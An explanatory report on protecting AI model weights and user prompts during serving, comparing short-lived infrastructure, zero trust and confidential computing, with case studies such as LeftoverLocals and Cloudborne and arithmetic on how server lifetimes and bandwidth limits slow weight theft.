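# Short-lived infrastructure and confidential computing in AI model serving

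## What has to be protected when an AI model is served, and from whom?

Serving an AI model means running a trained model to answer users' requests, as chat assistants, coding tools and medical transcription services do. The model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Users send prompts, which may contain source code, patient records or merger plans. The service has to keep both the weights and the prompts from unauthorized people. File storage and messaging services have a similar duty and meet much of it with encryption, but an AI service also has to compute on the weights and prompts, and it needs them unencrypted to do so.

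Engineers limit this exposure in two broad ways. They can make servers, credentials and stored data short-lived and check every access separately, so that an intruder finds little and cannot stay long. They can also use a processor that hides the computation from whoever runs the machine and proves to outsiders which software it is running. How far short lifetimes can substitute for hiding the computation depends on what is exposed, for how long, and who is trying to read it.

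### The path of a request

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual weights), each stored in one byte, so the whole model takes up 1 terabyte (TB). This size is realistic, since *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) puts the largest models of its time at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. Suppose also that the service runs on 100 servers, each with a complete copy of the model. (Real services may split one copy across several machines, which complicates the counting but leaves the problem much the same.) Each server has a general-purpose processor (CPU) and several graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic and have their own memory.

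Before the first user connects, the weights are stored as an encrypted file. A thief who copies the file at this stage cannot use it without the key, but may keep it in the hope of getting the key later, a tactic that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as "harvest now, decrypt later". A separate key management service holds the key and decrypts only for callers its policy allows. When one of the 100 servers starts, it fetches the file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into GPU memory. In an ordinary deployment, they stay there unencrypted until the server shuts down.

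A user's device encrypts a prompt before sending it, usually with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. This keeps eavesdroppers on the network from reading the prompt, but the protection ends inside the service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) identifies two places where the company's own systems need the readable text. An API server receives the prompt, splits it into tokens (the word fragments that a language model works on) and handles most of the logic around the request. An inference server then runs the model on accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips. Only the inference server receives the model's weights.

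Protecting only the CPU or only the GPU of an inference server would leave a gap. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a CPU process that handles the plaintext prompt, the tokenization and the weights, and launches the programs that the GPU runs. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that prompts, weights and the model's intermediate results also pass through GPU memory. Those results include the KV cache, a working record of the conversation so far that saves the model from recomputing it for every new token. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* counts the KV cache as plaintext, along with weights, prompts and responses.

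The response returns by the same route as the request. The model generates it token by token, and the API server sends it out encrypted. The server may then discard all the data from the request, as a stateless server does, or it may not. Many useful features depend on stored data. Prompt caching stores the processed form of text that users send repeatedly, and retrieval systems fetch a customer's documents from storage to add them to the prompt.

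A server has to decrypt the prompt and the weights before a language model can use them. The model multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights and adds up the products, and ordinary encryption scrambles those numbers so that the arithmetic no longer works. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the speed and scale that AI inference requires. Data in use, meaning data in memory or in a processor during computation, is therefore exposed even if the system encrypts everything in storage and in transit.

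### Two assets with different lives

The weights are identical on all 100 servers, so a thief needs only one of them. Suppose each server has a probability p of being breached within a year in a way that lets someone copy the weights. If breaches were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is about 9.5% for p = 0.1% and about 63% for p = 1%. But servers with the same software tend to have the same flaws, so breaches are not independent. The true figure probably lies between p and the result of the formula. These values of p are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real service.

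Weights keep their value for months, often for as long as the model remains competitive. An administrator can replace a suspect server in minutes, but the replacement loads the same terabyte of weights, and the developer cannot delete a copy that someone has already taken.

Deletion can reduce the exposure of prompts in a way that it cannot for weights, because each prompt is new and the server needs it only for the seconds it takes to answer. If the service spreads its load evenly, an intruder on one server out of 100 sees roughly one percent of the prompts that arrive while they have access. A prompt can stay sensitive long after the server has finished with it, though. A patient's diagnosis, for example, is still private decades after a model has summarised it.

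Prompts and weights also differ in size. A thousand-word prompt is a few kilobytes and would pass unnoticed in almost any traffic, whereas a thief has to move a terabyte to get the weights. Anthropic mentions limits on outgoing bandwidth as a possible extra safeguard for servers that hold unencrypted weights. Such a limit would slow the theft of a model but do almost nothing to stop a prompt from leaking.

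The assets also belong to different people. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the company that runs the machines, and the user wants to hide the prompt from both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals, and a system may meet one without the other. For instance, a developer could hide its weights from a cloud provider and still read every prompt. A forum essay, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, predicts that a single protected boundary will serve both purposes, so that stealing the weights would require breaking the same protections that cover users' queries.

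### Five attackers

Calling a system secure means little without saying who it is secure against. RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the kind of attacker it should withstand. An attacker's position matters at least as much as skill when comparing short-lived infrastructure with confidential computing, and five positions cover most cases.

**The outsider** has no account on the machines and may look like any other customer. He gets into the serving software through a bug, perhaps in the code that reads prompts or in the software beneath it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name the Linux kernel, the container software Docker and the machine-learning library PyTorch as components whose flaws could endanger even a hardware-isolated server. If he gains control of the serving program, he can access everything it can, including unencrypted weights and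 the prompts passing through. Hiding the program's memory from the rest of the machine doesn't prevent this, because he controls the program that reads it.

**Other tenants** rent parts of the same hardware. Cloud providers divide a physical machine into virtual machines, and a program called the hypervisor keeps them apart. A hostile tenant can try to break out of its virtual machine into the hypervisor or a neighbour's virtual machine. It can also use side channels, inferring secrets from indirect signs such as the timing of a shared cache. A developer that rents whole machines removes most of these opportunities.

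**The operator's administrators** work for the party that runs the machines and control the host software legitimately, so they don't need an exploit. In a conventional deployment, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential serving, states that a cloud host can also analyse the traffic between the user and the virtual machine. Administrators can also use the control plane, the set of interfaces for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring servers, without logging in to the server concerned.

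An outsider who takes over the host gains the same powers as its operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, acknowledges this in its threat model by referring to a platform's "owner/operator/pwner". "Pwner" is hacker slang for someone who has seized control of a machine.

**The insider at the model developer** may write the serving code, approve changes to it or manage the encryption keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account at a cloud provider could steal the weights without touching a server that runs the model. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the key that protects them, edits the key's access policy to include himself, and decrypts the weights. A real insider with the same account could do the same. An insider's access to prompts can be at least as strong, since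 *OpenPcc* notes that a provider that controls both its hardware and its software can read essentially all inference data. Where a developer runs its own data centres, it employs both the administrator and this insider, but the administrator controls the machines, while the insider controls the code and the keys.

**The person with physical access** may be a technician, a burglar or a government that seizes a data centre. In a cold boot attack, this person restarts the machine or moves its memory chips to another one quickly enough to read the data they still hold. An attacker can also intercept data on the wires between the CPU and GPU. Such attackers are hard to stop by technical means alone. In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and that it would meanwhile rely on its compute providers for the security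 of the data centre and the hypervisor. Anthropic had an explicit plan for confidential inference, but it still depended on its suppliers' good conduct for two of the five positions.

All five are trying to obtain secrets. An operator shutting down the service is a separate problem, which neither short-lived infrastructure nor confidential computing can prevent.

### The terms of the debate

*Zero trust* is a security design in which no user, device or program gets access merely because of its place in the network. The analyst John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, and the standard definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in Special Publication 800-207. There, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, describe a set of ideas for making precise access decisions, request by request and with the least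 privilege that will do, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Their seven tenets ask an organisation to:

1. treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect;
2. secure all communication, wherever in the network it takes place;
3. grant access to each resource one session at a time;
4. decide on access by a policy that takes in the current state of the user, the device and the surroundings;
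5. monitor the integrity of its own equipment;
6. enforce authentication and authorisation strictly before each access, and repeat them as needed;
7. collect information about its systems and use it to improve the policy.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later practice guide, still builds on these principles.

Zero trust relies on a checkpoint, where one component decides on a request and another enforces the decision. Rose and colleagues call the area behind the checkpoint the implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone counts as safe because everyone has passed security. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to the resource, which shrinks the zone but does not eliminate it. In a serving system, the checkpoint might stand in front of the key management service. Once a server has passed it and decrypted the weights, the server's memory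 is inside the trust zone, and an administrator who can read that memory has no further checkpoint to pass. Whoever runs the checkpoint is also a risk, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to such an architecture.

*Ephemerality* is the practice of giving servers, processes, credentials or data a short life and then destroying them. The idea predates large AI services. MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2021) includes it as "Maximize Transience; Minimize Persistence", and NIST's catalogue of security controls lists it as non-persistence (SI-14). The control, which SPARTA's *SI-14* reproduces for spacecraft builders, requires components to start in a known state and to end with the session or at a set interval. According to a text on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's website, sophisticated attackers will sometimes succeed over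 a long enough period, so defenders should leave them too little time to find a weakness and complete an attack. This reasoning is weaker for an attacker who already has the necessary access when the server starts.

*Trusted computing* means hardware-backed checks on which software a machine has started. Secure boot blocks software that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot records what does load, using a small chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) to store a cryptographic hash that changes if any stage of the boot process changes. Anthropic plans to use such measurements to establish that a server is running signed and reviewed code with its debugging features off. These checks do not by themselves encrypt memory, so even when a machine has booted the right software, someone who controls the layer below that software can read the data it is processing.

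*Confidential computing* protects data in use by performing the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Even the host operating system's kernel cannot read a TEE's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it. A whole virtual machine that runs this way, for example with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, is called a confidential virtual machine. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor, its firmware and the program inside the TEE, but for secrecy it does not include the operator's hypervisor.

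*Attestation* lets a remote party verify all this. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs a statement of the result. The remote party checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and only then sends a secret, such as a user's prompt or the key to the weights. The statement only identifies the software. To find out whether that software has bugs or quietly logs what it decrypts, people have to read the code and confirm that the loaded program was built from it.

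Zero trust and confidential computing overlap in practice, and marketing has blurred the terms further. In March 2026 NVIDIA published a design for running proprietary models on machines whose operators must not see the models. The news summary *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) lists its ingredients as encrypted processor memory, confidential GPUs and attestation before key release, which together amount to confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls the design zero-trust because it removes implicit trust in the host. That usage is defensible, since NIST's principle is to trust nothing because of its position, and there is little other reason to trust a hypervisor. VentureBeat, writing about the same line of products, described hardware confidentiality as a way to enforce zero-trust principles,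 not a replacement for them.

Zero trust and confidential computing are therefore compatible, but they differ in what enforces the distrust. Software checks, short-lived credentials and frequent rebuilding can enforce it, but the operator normally administers these measures, and an administrator with enough privileges can change the rules. If the processor enforces it, the administrator loses that power, but the model owner and the user have to rely on the company that made the chip.

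## How does a serving system built from short-lived parts work, and what does it guarantee?

Suppose the operator of the service with 100 servers wants nothing in it to last longer than necessary. The operator builds every server from an approved disk image, replaces each server daily, issues credentials that last an hour and gives administrators access only on request. The operator also runs risky jobs in throwaway virtual machines and blocks outgoing traffic except to a few approved destinations. The table lists each part's lifetime. These settings are plausible examples, but real operators choose their own.

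| Part | What expires | Lifetime in the example | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed image | Approval to start new servers from it | 30 days | The check at deployment |
| Server | The running system, its memory and its local disk | 24 hours | The scheduler |
| Workload identity | A certificate or token that identifies a program | 1 hour, with automatic renewal | The service that receives it |
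| Administrator access | Permission to log in to one server | 1 hour, after approval | The access broker and the server |
| MicroVM | A virtual machine for a single job | Seconds or minutes | The host underneath it |
| Outgoing-traffic rule | Nothing, because the rule is permanent | None | The network outside the server |

The operator, or a cloud provider working for it, runs everything in the right-hand column.

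### Servers built from a signed image

An image is a complete copy of the disk from which a server starts, including the operating system, the GPU drivers and the serving software. In an immutable design, engineers make changes by editing the image's build instructions rather than patching running servers. A build system then produces a new image and signs its hash, and a check at deployment refuses any image without a valid signature. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to serving models on Google's managed version of the Kubernetes scheduler, recommends this check for both software and weights. Signing the weights reveals tampering but doesn't prevent theft, since a thief can still copy a signed file.

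A signature also remains valid after someone finds a security flaw in the software it covers. The operator has to withdraw approval from old images, so the example limits approval to 30 days.

With a 24-hour limit and 100 servers, the scheduler replaces one server about every 14 minutes. It stops sending the old server new requests, lets it finish the current ones, destroys it and starts a replacement from the image. This removes any malware that existed only in the old server's memory or on its disk. An intruder who breaks into a server at a random moment has 12 hours on average, and never more than 24, before the scheduler destroys it.

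That calculation assumes the intruder cannot get back in. The replacement starts from the same image and has the same bugs, so an attacker with a working exploit can use it again. If getting back in takes ten minutes, the attacker still controls the server for 99.3% of each day. Rebuilding helps much more when the new image contains a fix, or when the intruder got in with a password that no longer works. Its most reliable benefit may be routine patching, because an operator that replaces every server daily can put a fix on all of them within a day.

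Each replacement server also has to fetch the weights and have them decrypted, so daily rebuilding requires 100 decryptions a day. The key management service has to distinguish each genuine new server from an impostor.

### Credentials that expire

SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, and SPIRE, software that implements it, make that distinction without a password stored in the image, which would be on all 100 servers and last as long as the image. A SPIRE agent runs on each machine and first proves which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider or with the machine's TPM. When the serving program requests an identity, the agent uses the operating system's kernel to identify the calling process. If the process matches an entry on a list of approved programs, the agent gives it a short-lived certificate from a central server. The agent fetches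 a new certificate before the old one expires.

SPIRE's developers call these checks attestation, but the checks are usually weaker than the hardware attestation used in confidential computing. The agent relies on the kernel for information about the calling process, so anyone who controls the kernel can obtain the program's identity.

Cloud providers offer a similar service called workload identity federation. The Kubernetes cluster gives a program a signed token, which the cloud's token service verifies and exchanges for a temporary credential. Google Cloud recommends this for all production clusters. *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026) describes inference programs using it to fetch model weights from storage without a long-lived key.

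The service that receives a credential enforces the expiry by comparing the credential's time limit with its own clock. A thief who copies a one-hour credential and leaves can use it for an hour at most, whereas a stolen permanent key works until somebody notices and revokes it. But a thief who uses the credential to get the weights decrypted within that hour still has the weights after it expires. An intruder who remains on the server can also request a new credential every hour, just as the legitimate program does.

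Just-in-time access applies the same idea to people. Administrators have no standing permission to log in. An administrator who needs to investigate a fault asks an access broker, a colleague approves the request, and the broker issues a certificate that works on one server for an hour. Someone who steals the administrator's laptop after the certificate expires can't use it to log in without also deceiving a colleague. Google Cloud recommends strict limits on remote logins, command-line access to running programs and machine-level debugging, but it gives no lifetimes for just-in-time access.

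SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, checks a certificate's expiry only when a session opens, so the broker has to close sessions that outlast their certificates. Somebody also has to administer the broker. An administrator of the physical host can bypass this procedure by reading the server's memory from outside.

### Throwaway machines and closed exits

Some jobs in a serving system are riskier than others, such as running code the model wrote or opening a file a user uploaded. An operator can run each of these in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. A container is lighter, but it shares the host's kernel with other containers, so a single kernel bug can expose them all. Stealth Cloud, a vendor of privacy-focused hosting, reports that Amazon's open-source Firecracker software starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds and needs about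 5 megabytes of memory for each. That is fast and small enough for an operator to create a microVM for every job and destroy it afterwards.

Reloading the model for every reply would keep users waiting too long. Loading a terabyte of weights at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds, 800 times as long as starting the microVM. Inference servers therefore keep the weights loaded and process many users' requests side by side in the same GPU memory. This leaves users exposed to any flaw in the inference program they share, even if fresh microVMs protect them from each other's malicious files.

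The operator can also restrict where a server may send data. An allow-list names the few destinations an inference server needs, such as the weight store, the key management service and the API server, and the network drops traffic to any other destination. The rule has to operate outside the server, because an intruder with full control of the server could delete any rule stored there. Google Cloud recommends denying outgoing traffic by default. It also offers a perimeter around an organisation's cloud storage and services, which it says will keep data inside even when an attacker has stolen valid credentials.

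Deno's *Security* describes sandboxes for AI-generated code. Each sandbox is a short-lived virtual machine that holds a placeholder instead of the real API key, and the platform inserts the real key when a request leaves for an approved host. Malicious code in the sandbox therefore has no real key to steal, although it can presumably still send requests to the approved host while the sandbox is running.

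An inference server has to reply to its users, so an allow-list can't block that outbound channel. An intruder who controls the serving program could open an ordinary account and have other people's prompts sent to it as replies.

### The argument that keeping nothing is enough

Supporters of short-lived infrastructure sometimes make the stronger claim that a server that keeps no data has none to leak later. Stealth Cloud, which sells a service on this basis, argues that once a server is gone, no court can demand its contents, no investigator can examine it and no old data can leak from it. MITRE and NIST, which sell no such service, recommend non-persistence for the more modest purpose of limiting an attacker's opportunities.

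For stored prompts the strong claim is largely right, and some arithmetic shows how much it is worth. Suppose the service answers a million prompts a day and takes ten seconds over each. The average number in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes, a result known as Little's law:

1,000,000 / 86,400 per second × 10 seconds ≈ 116 prompts

If the service deletes each prompt as soon as it has responded, the whole fleet holds about 116 prompts at any moment. A service that logs prompts for 30 days holds 30 million. Someone who copied everything once would get roughly 260,000 times as many prompts from the service with logs. Deletion also protects past prompts from people whom no access rule would stop, such as a future owner of the company or a court that asks for old records.

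The advantage shrinks if the attacker stays, because an intruder who spends a day on one server sees about 10,000 prompts whether or not the server deletes them afterwards. Discarding prompts also doesn't protect the weights, which the server holds for its full 24-hour lifetime.

The operator is harder to guard against, because it can read a server's memory through the hypervisor while the server is running, save a snapshot just before destroying it, or copy the traffic at the point where the service decrypts it. Destroying the server doesn't prove that nobody made a copy. Copies can also be made by accident. When a program crashes, the operating system may write its memory to disk for debugging, and an error log may include the prompt that caused the error. Google Cloud advises against logging prompts and responses unless the organisation's policy explicitly permits it, but logging is a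 setting that an administrator can change.

Destroying servers quickly also makes it harder for honest operators to investigate a break-in. Stealth Cloud presents forensic analysis as a threat to privacy, but operators also use it to find out what an intruder took. A short-lived system therefore has to send its security logs to more permanent storage. Those logs need enough detail to reconstruct an attack, but they must not contain the prompts. Google Cloud's advice to record every access to model files and every use of sensitive keys fits this purpose.

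Google offers short-lived credentials alongside hardware protection, not as a replacement for it. Messenger and Kularathna put workload identity and confidential computing in the same first phase of deployment. Google Cloud says its confidential machines protect the weights against the hypervisor and the infrastructure operator, but not against flaws in the application or authorised users with access to the machine. It recommends tight restrictions on administrators to cover those users. Google has an obvious reason to recommend both products because it sells both, but they do address different attackers.

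### What survived the reset

Even an honest operator can fail to delete everything. In serverless computing, a cloud provider starts a customer's program whenever a request arrives. Amazon's serverless service, Lambda, runs these programs in microVMs, and it often keeps a microVM "warm" for a while to reuse for later calls to the same function, because starting a new one adds delay. Stealth Cloud describes these microVMs as "destroyed after execution", but temporary files and variables in memory can survive from one call to the next. A carelessly written function that serves many users can therefore leak one user's prompt to another.

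A shorter lifetime would solve this problem, since an instance that handles only one call has no other caller to leak data to. Stealth Cloud claims to run its own service this way, without warm instances. Commercial pressure often works against short lifetimes, though. Unikraft, which sells infrastructure for AI agents, writes in *Release 12 “Thebe” is here* that agents need to be able to sleep when idle and wake in exactly the same state. To make that possible, the system has to store an agent's state while it sleeps.

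#### LeftoverLocals: data left in GPU memory

The remaining cases show that rebuilding a server does not reset everything inside or beneath it. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested 11 devices from seven GPU vendors and found that some from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD did not clear their local memory between programs. Local memory is a small, fast working area inside the GPU. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, and an attacker's program could read all of it, about 5.5 megabytes, each time it ran. For a model with seven billion parameters, the leaked data added up to 181 megabytes per query.

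The researchers used these fragments to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user. About 80 megabytes of stolen weights were enough to identify which public model the victim was running, and an attacker could download the same model. The model's last layer multiplies a 128-megabyte table of weights by a list of numbers only 4 kilobytes long, and the list fitted entirely in local memory. The attacker copied the list, multiplied it by the public weights and recovered the reply token by token, with a few errors.

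The demonstration took place under conditions that favored the attacker. The researchers replaced one routine in the victim's software with their own version, which they considered closer to standard practice. The attack also depended on public weights, so it would not work in the same form against a model with secret weights, although fragments of that model would still leak. And the attacker had to share the GPU with the victim. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought large cloud providers were unlikely to allow this, but they could not confirm it. NVIDIA, whose GPUs dominate the AI market, told them its devices were not affected.

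Replacing the server more often would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker read the data in the brief gap before the next program overwrote it, and that gap is shorter than any server's lifetime. To prevent this, the GPU has to clear its memory before anyone else's program can run. One AMD driver already cleared memory, but as a separate step, so an attacker's program could run just before it.

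AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's remedy, a mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears leftover data between them. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024 and was still extending it to more products in 2025. It slows some workloads, and an administrator has to switch it on. In February 2025 AMD disclosed a similar leak from the GPU's much larger main memory. AMD reports that Linux kernel 6.10 fixed this leak and that it probably never affected products using ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing. An operator that destroys a microVM after each job therefore still has to check that the job's data is cleared from the GPU.

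#### Cloudborne: firmware that outlived the customer

A server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. The controller has its own software and storage, and it can read the main computer's memory. *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), by the security company Eclypsium, describes a 2018 test of whether changes to this controller would survive when IBM's SoftLayer cloud service passed a physical server from one customer to the next.

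The researchers rented a server and recorded its serial number. They made a harmless change to one bit of a comment in the controller's firmware and created an extra administrator account on the controller. Then they returned the server and rented more machines from a different user account until they got the same one back. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra administrator account, but the controller still had the altered firmware, its old logs and its root password. A real attacker could have left spying software in the firmware instead.

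IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, as The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) pointed out, so it had an interest in a high score. But IBM accepted the substance of the finding. It began reinstalling the firmware on every controller, erasing the logs and generating new passwords before passing a server on. IBM found no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

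Shorter rentals would have made Cloudborne worse. Setting up a server took about 45 minutes, so an attacker who rented and returned machines quickly could have tampered with many in a week. IBM's fix extended the reset to a part the old process had missed, without changing how often the reset happened.

IBM has dealt with its own case, but the general weakness persists. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how the manufacturer Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes and more than a year, ending in January 2026, to repair the checks that should keep unauthorised firmware off its controllers. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, pointed out that reinstalling the operating system writes only to the host's disk and leaves the controller untouched. Upgrading the firmware may not be enough either, since an implant that researchers found in 2021 faked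 the upgrade and stayed in place. An operator that rebuilds its servers every day therefore needs a separate way to verify their firmware.

#### CVE-2025-23266: a container that took over its host

In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The toolkit runs a helper program with high privileges on the host while it prepares a container. Because of a configuration mistake, an attacker could use a setting in the container's image to make the helper load their code. Wiz showed that a three-line build file was enough to gain full control of the host. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

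The flaw was most dangerous for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz estimated that it affected 37% of cloud environments and warned that an attacker could steal the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. That estimate counts environments that had the flaw, whether or not anyone had attacked them. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator (Positive Technologies, *PT-2025-29902*, 2025). Wiz had already reported two similar flaws in the same toolkit, according to Red Hot Cyber.

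A service that runs only its own software would have blocked the attack by requiring signed images, because the attacker could not have introduced a malicious container. Signed images are less help to a provider that runs other people's containers. Such a provider would have limited the damage by giving each customer a separate virtual machine, because an attacker who escaped the container would have reached only their own virtual machine. Wiz similarly warned against relying on containers as the only form of isolation, in a passage quoted in MalwareTips' *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*.

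Shorter container lifetimes would not have helped, because the attack happened while the container was starting. Rebuilding the host every day would have ended the attacker's control within 24 hours, but an attacker who fully controls the host can start copying other customers' models and prompts immediately.

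## How short would a server's life have to be to prevent theft of the weights?

An intruder who takes over a server can start copying the weights at once, but copying a large model takes time. Destroying every server before a copy is complete might therefore prevent the theft. This idea can be tested with simple arithmetic.

Let S be the size of the weights and b the rate at which data can leave a server. Let L be the server's lifetime, and let d be the break-in time, measured from the server's creation until the intruder can read its weights. The intruder then has L − d left for copying, so one life of one server yields at most

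b × (L − d)

and a complete copy takes this many lives, rounded up:

S / (b × (L − d))

The yield is zero if L is no longer than d. Otherwise, the intruder can copy the whole model over enough server lives. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the intruder gets back in every time and copies at full speed until the server shuts down.

In the running example, S is 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A copy takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or about 22 hours if the operator limits each server to 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Even with that limit, daily rebuilding is too slow, because an intruder who breaks in within ten minutes of a rebuild has almost 24 hours to copy the weights. Hourly rebuilding leaves the intruder 50 minutes, enough to copy 37.5 GB, so a full copy takes 27 lives. These can be successive lives of one server or one life on each of 27 servers.

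The table shows other lifetimes, with the same limit of 100 Mbit/s per server and the same ten-minute break-in.

| Lifetime | Most that one life yields | Lives needed | Time using one server | Time using all 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The whole model | 1 | 22 hours | 23 minutes |
| 1 hour | 37.5 GB | 27 | 27 hours | 23 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 3.75 GB | 267 | 2.8 days | 43 minutes |
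| 11 minutes | 0.75 GB | 1,334 | 10 days | 2.6 hours |
| 10 minutes | Nothing | No number is enough | Never | Never |

Cutting the lifetime from a day to an hour delays an intruder on one server by about four hours but doesn't delay an intruder on all 100 servers. Nearly all the protection comes from cutting the last few minutes, as L approaches d. An operator who relies on this protection has to know d accurately, and d depends on the attacker's skill and preparation. An administrator who can already read the host's memory doesn't need to break in, so no useful lifetime prevents that person from taking the weights.

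### How fast intruders work

Most public figures on intrusion speed come from companies that sell security products, and the figures describe ordinary corporate and cloud systems. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the company reports an average of 29 minutes and a minimum of 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) mentions a case in which data began leaving within four minutes of first access.

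The security company Sysdig observed an attack on an Amazon cloud environment on November 28, 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker went from first access to administrator rights in eight minutes.

None of these figures measures d directly. They cover only the time after an intruder gets in. A well-defended inference server may also take longer to break into than a typical company's network. Both vendors benefit commercially when customers believe that attacks are fast. The figures are still useful for testing how much d matters.

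With a one-hour lifetime and the 100 Mbit/s limit, an intruder who takes 29 minutes to break in needs 44 server lives to steal the weights. One who takes eight minutes needs 26, and one who takes 27 seconds needs 23. The fastest intruder breaks in about 64 times as fast as the slowest but still needs about half as many lives. Uncertainty about d therefore makes little difference when servers live for an hour, but it becomes decisive if the operator wants intruders to get no data at all, because the lifetime then has to be shorter than the fastest intruder's break-in time.

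ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) describes an intrusion investigated by the security company Sygnia. The attacker worked alone with AI tools and took 72 hours to do a job that would normally take one person several weeks. Replacing servers every hour would not necessarily stop a 72-hour attack, because an intruder can find flaws and collect credentials over many server lifetimes, then use them on a new server built from the same image. In the formula, d therefore covers only the steps that the intruder has to repeat on each new server, and with preparation those could take seconds.

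The time needed to load the weights sets a minimum lifetime. Loading 1 TB over a 100 Gbit/s connection takes 80 seconds, so a server with a 27-second life would shut down before it could answer a request. An operator could finish loading before exposing the server to users, and then expose it for only 27 seconds. Each server would live for 107 seconds and spend a quarter of that time serving users. The service would need about 400 servers to do the work of 100, and any reply that took longer than 27 seconds would have to move to another machine partway through.

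A ten-minute lifetime is less wasteful. Loading would take 13% of each server's life, so 116 servers could do the work of 100. The weight store would have to send about 1.5 terabits per second continuously. An operator could build such a system, but it would stop only intruders who need at least ten minutes.

### Why the count has to outlive the servers

Destroying a server partway through a theft doesn't make the intruder start over, because every server holds the same weights. An intruder who has taken the first 37.5 GB from one server can take the next 37.5 GB from any other, or from the same server after a rebuild. To make the stolen part useless, the developer would have to replace the model on every server, because the intruder could complete the copy from any server still running the old one.

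A cap on the total data leaving each server has the same problem if the count restarts with the server. Suppose the operator cuts off any server that has sent 30 GB. If servers are rebuilt hourly and the count restarts each time, one server can send 720 GB a day and the fleet 72 TB. Rebuilding more often would weaken this cap.

The total therefore has to cover the whole fleet and carry over from one server's life to the next. A gateway between the servers and the outside network could store it. If the operator also rebuilds the gateway regularly, the total has to be stored somewhere else during each rebuild. Some part of the system has to last longer than the servers, and that part becomes a target. An intruder who controls it can reset the total, and an administrator can raise the limit.

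The lowest workable limit on outgoing data depends on how much the service legitimately sends. A million replies a day, averaging 6 kilobytes of text each, total 6 GB. The operator might set the limit at 12 GB a day to leave room for busy periods. Taking 1 TB would then need at least 83 days, or about 167 days if the intruder used only the spare 6 GB a day and didn't displace customers' replies. The limit works at any server lifetime and gives the operator months to notice the theft.

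Large services can't set their limits as low, because they send more data to users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is roughly 600 GB at six bytes a word. With a daily limit just above this, an intruder who replaced every reply with stolen data could take a terabyte in under two days, but the company would surely notice. If the limit were 5% above normal traffic and the intruder used only that spare 30 GB a day, the theft would take 33 days. Separate limits for each data centre would further slow an intruder confined to one of them. Services that return images, audio or large files would need higher limits.

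### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth to protect its own models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), which it published with the release of Claude Opus 4, describes "preliminary" controls on data leaving the environments that hold model weights. The company considered these controls more experimental than its other new measures and gave no figures for the limits. It expected to lower the limits over time, until copying a model without detection would be very difficult even for someone who had already compromised much of its infrastructure. To introduce the limits, its engineers also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved their ability to detect attacks.

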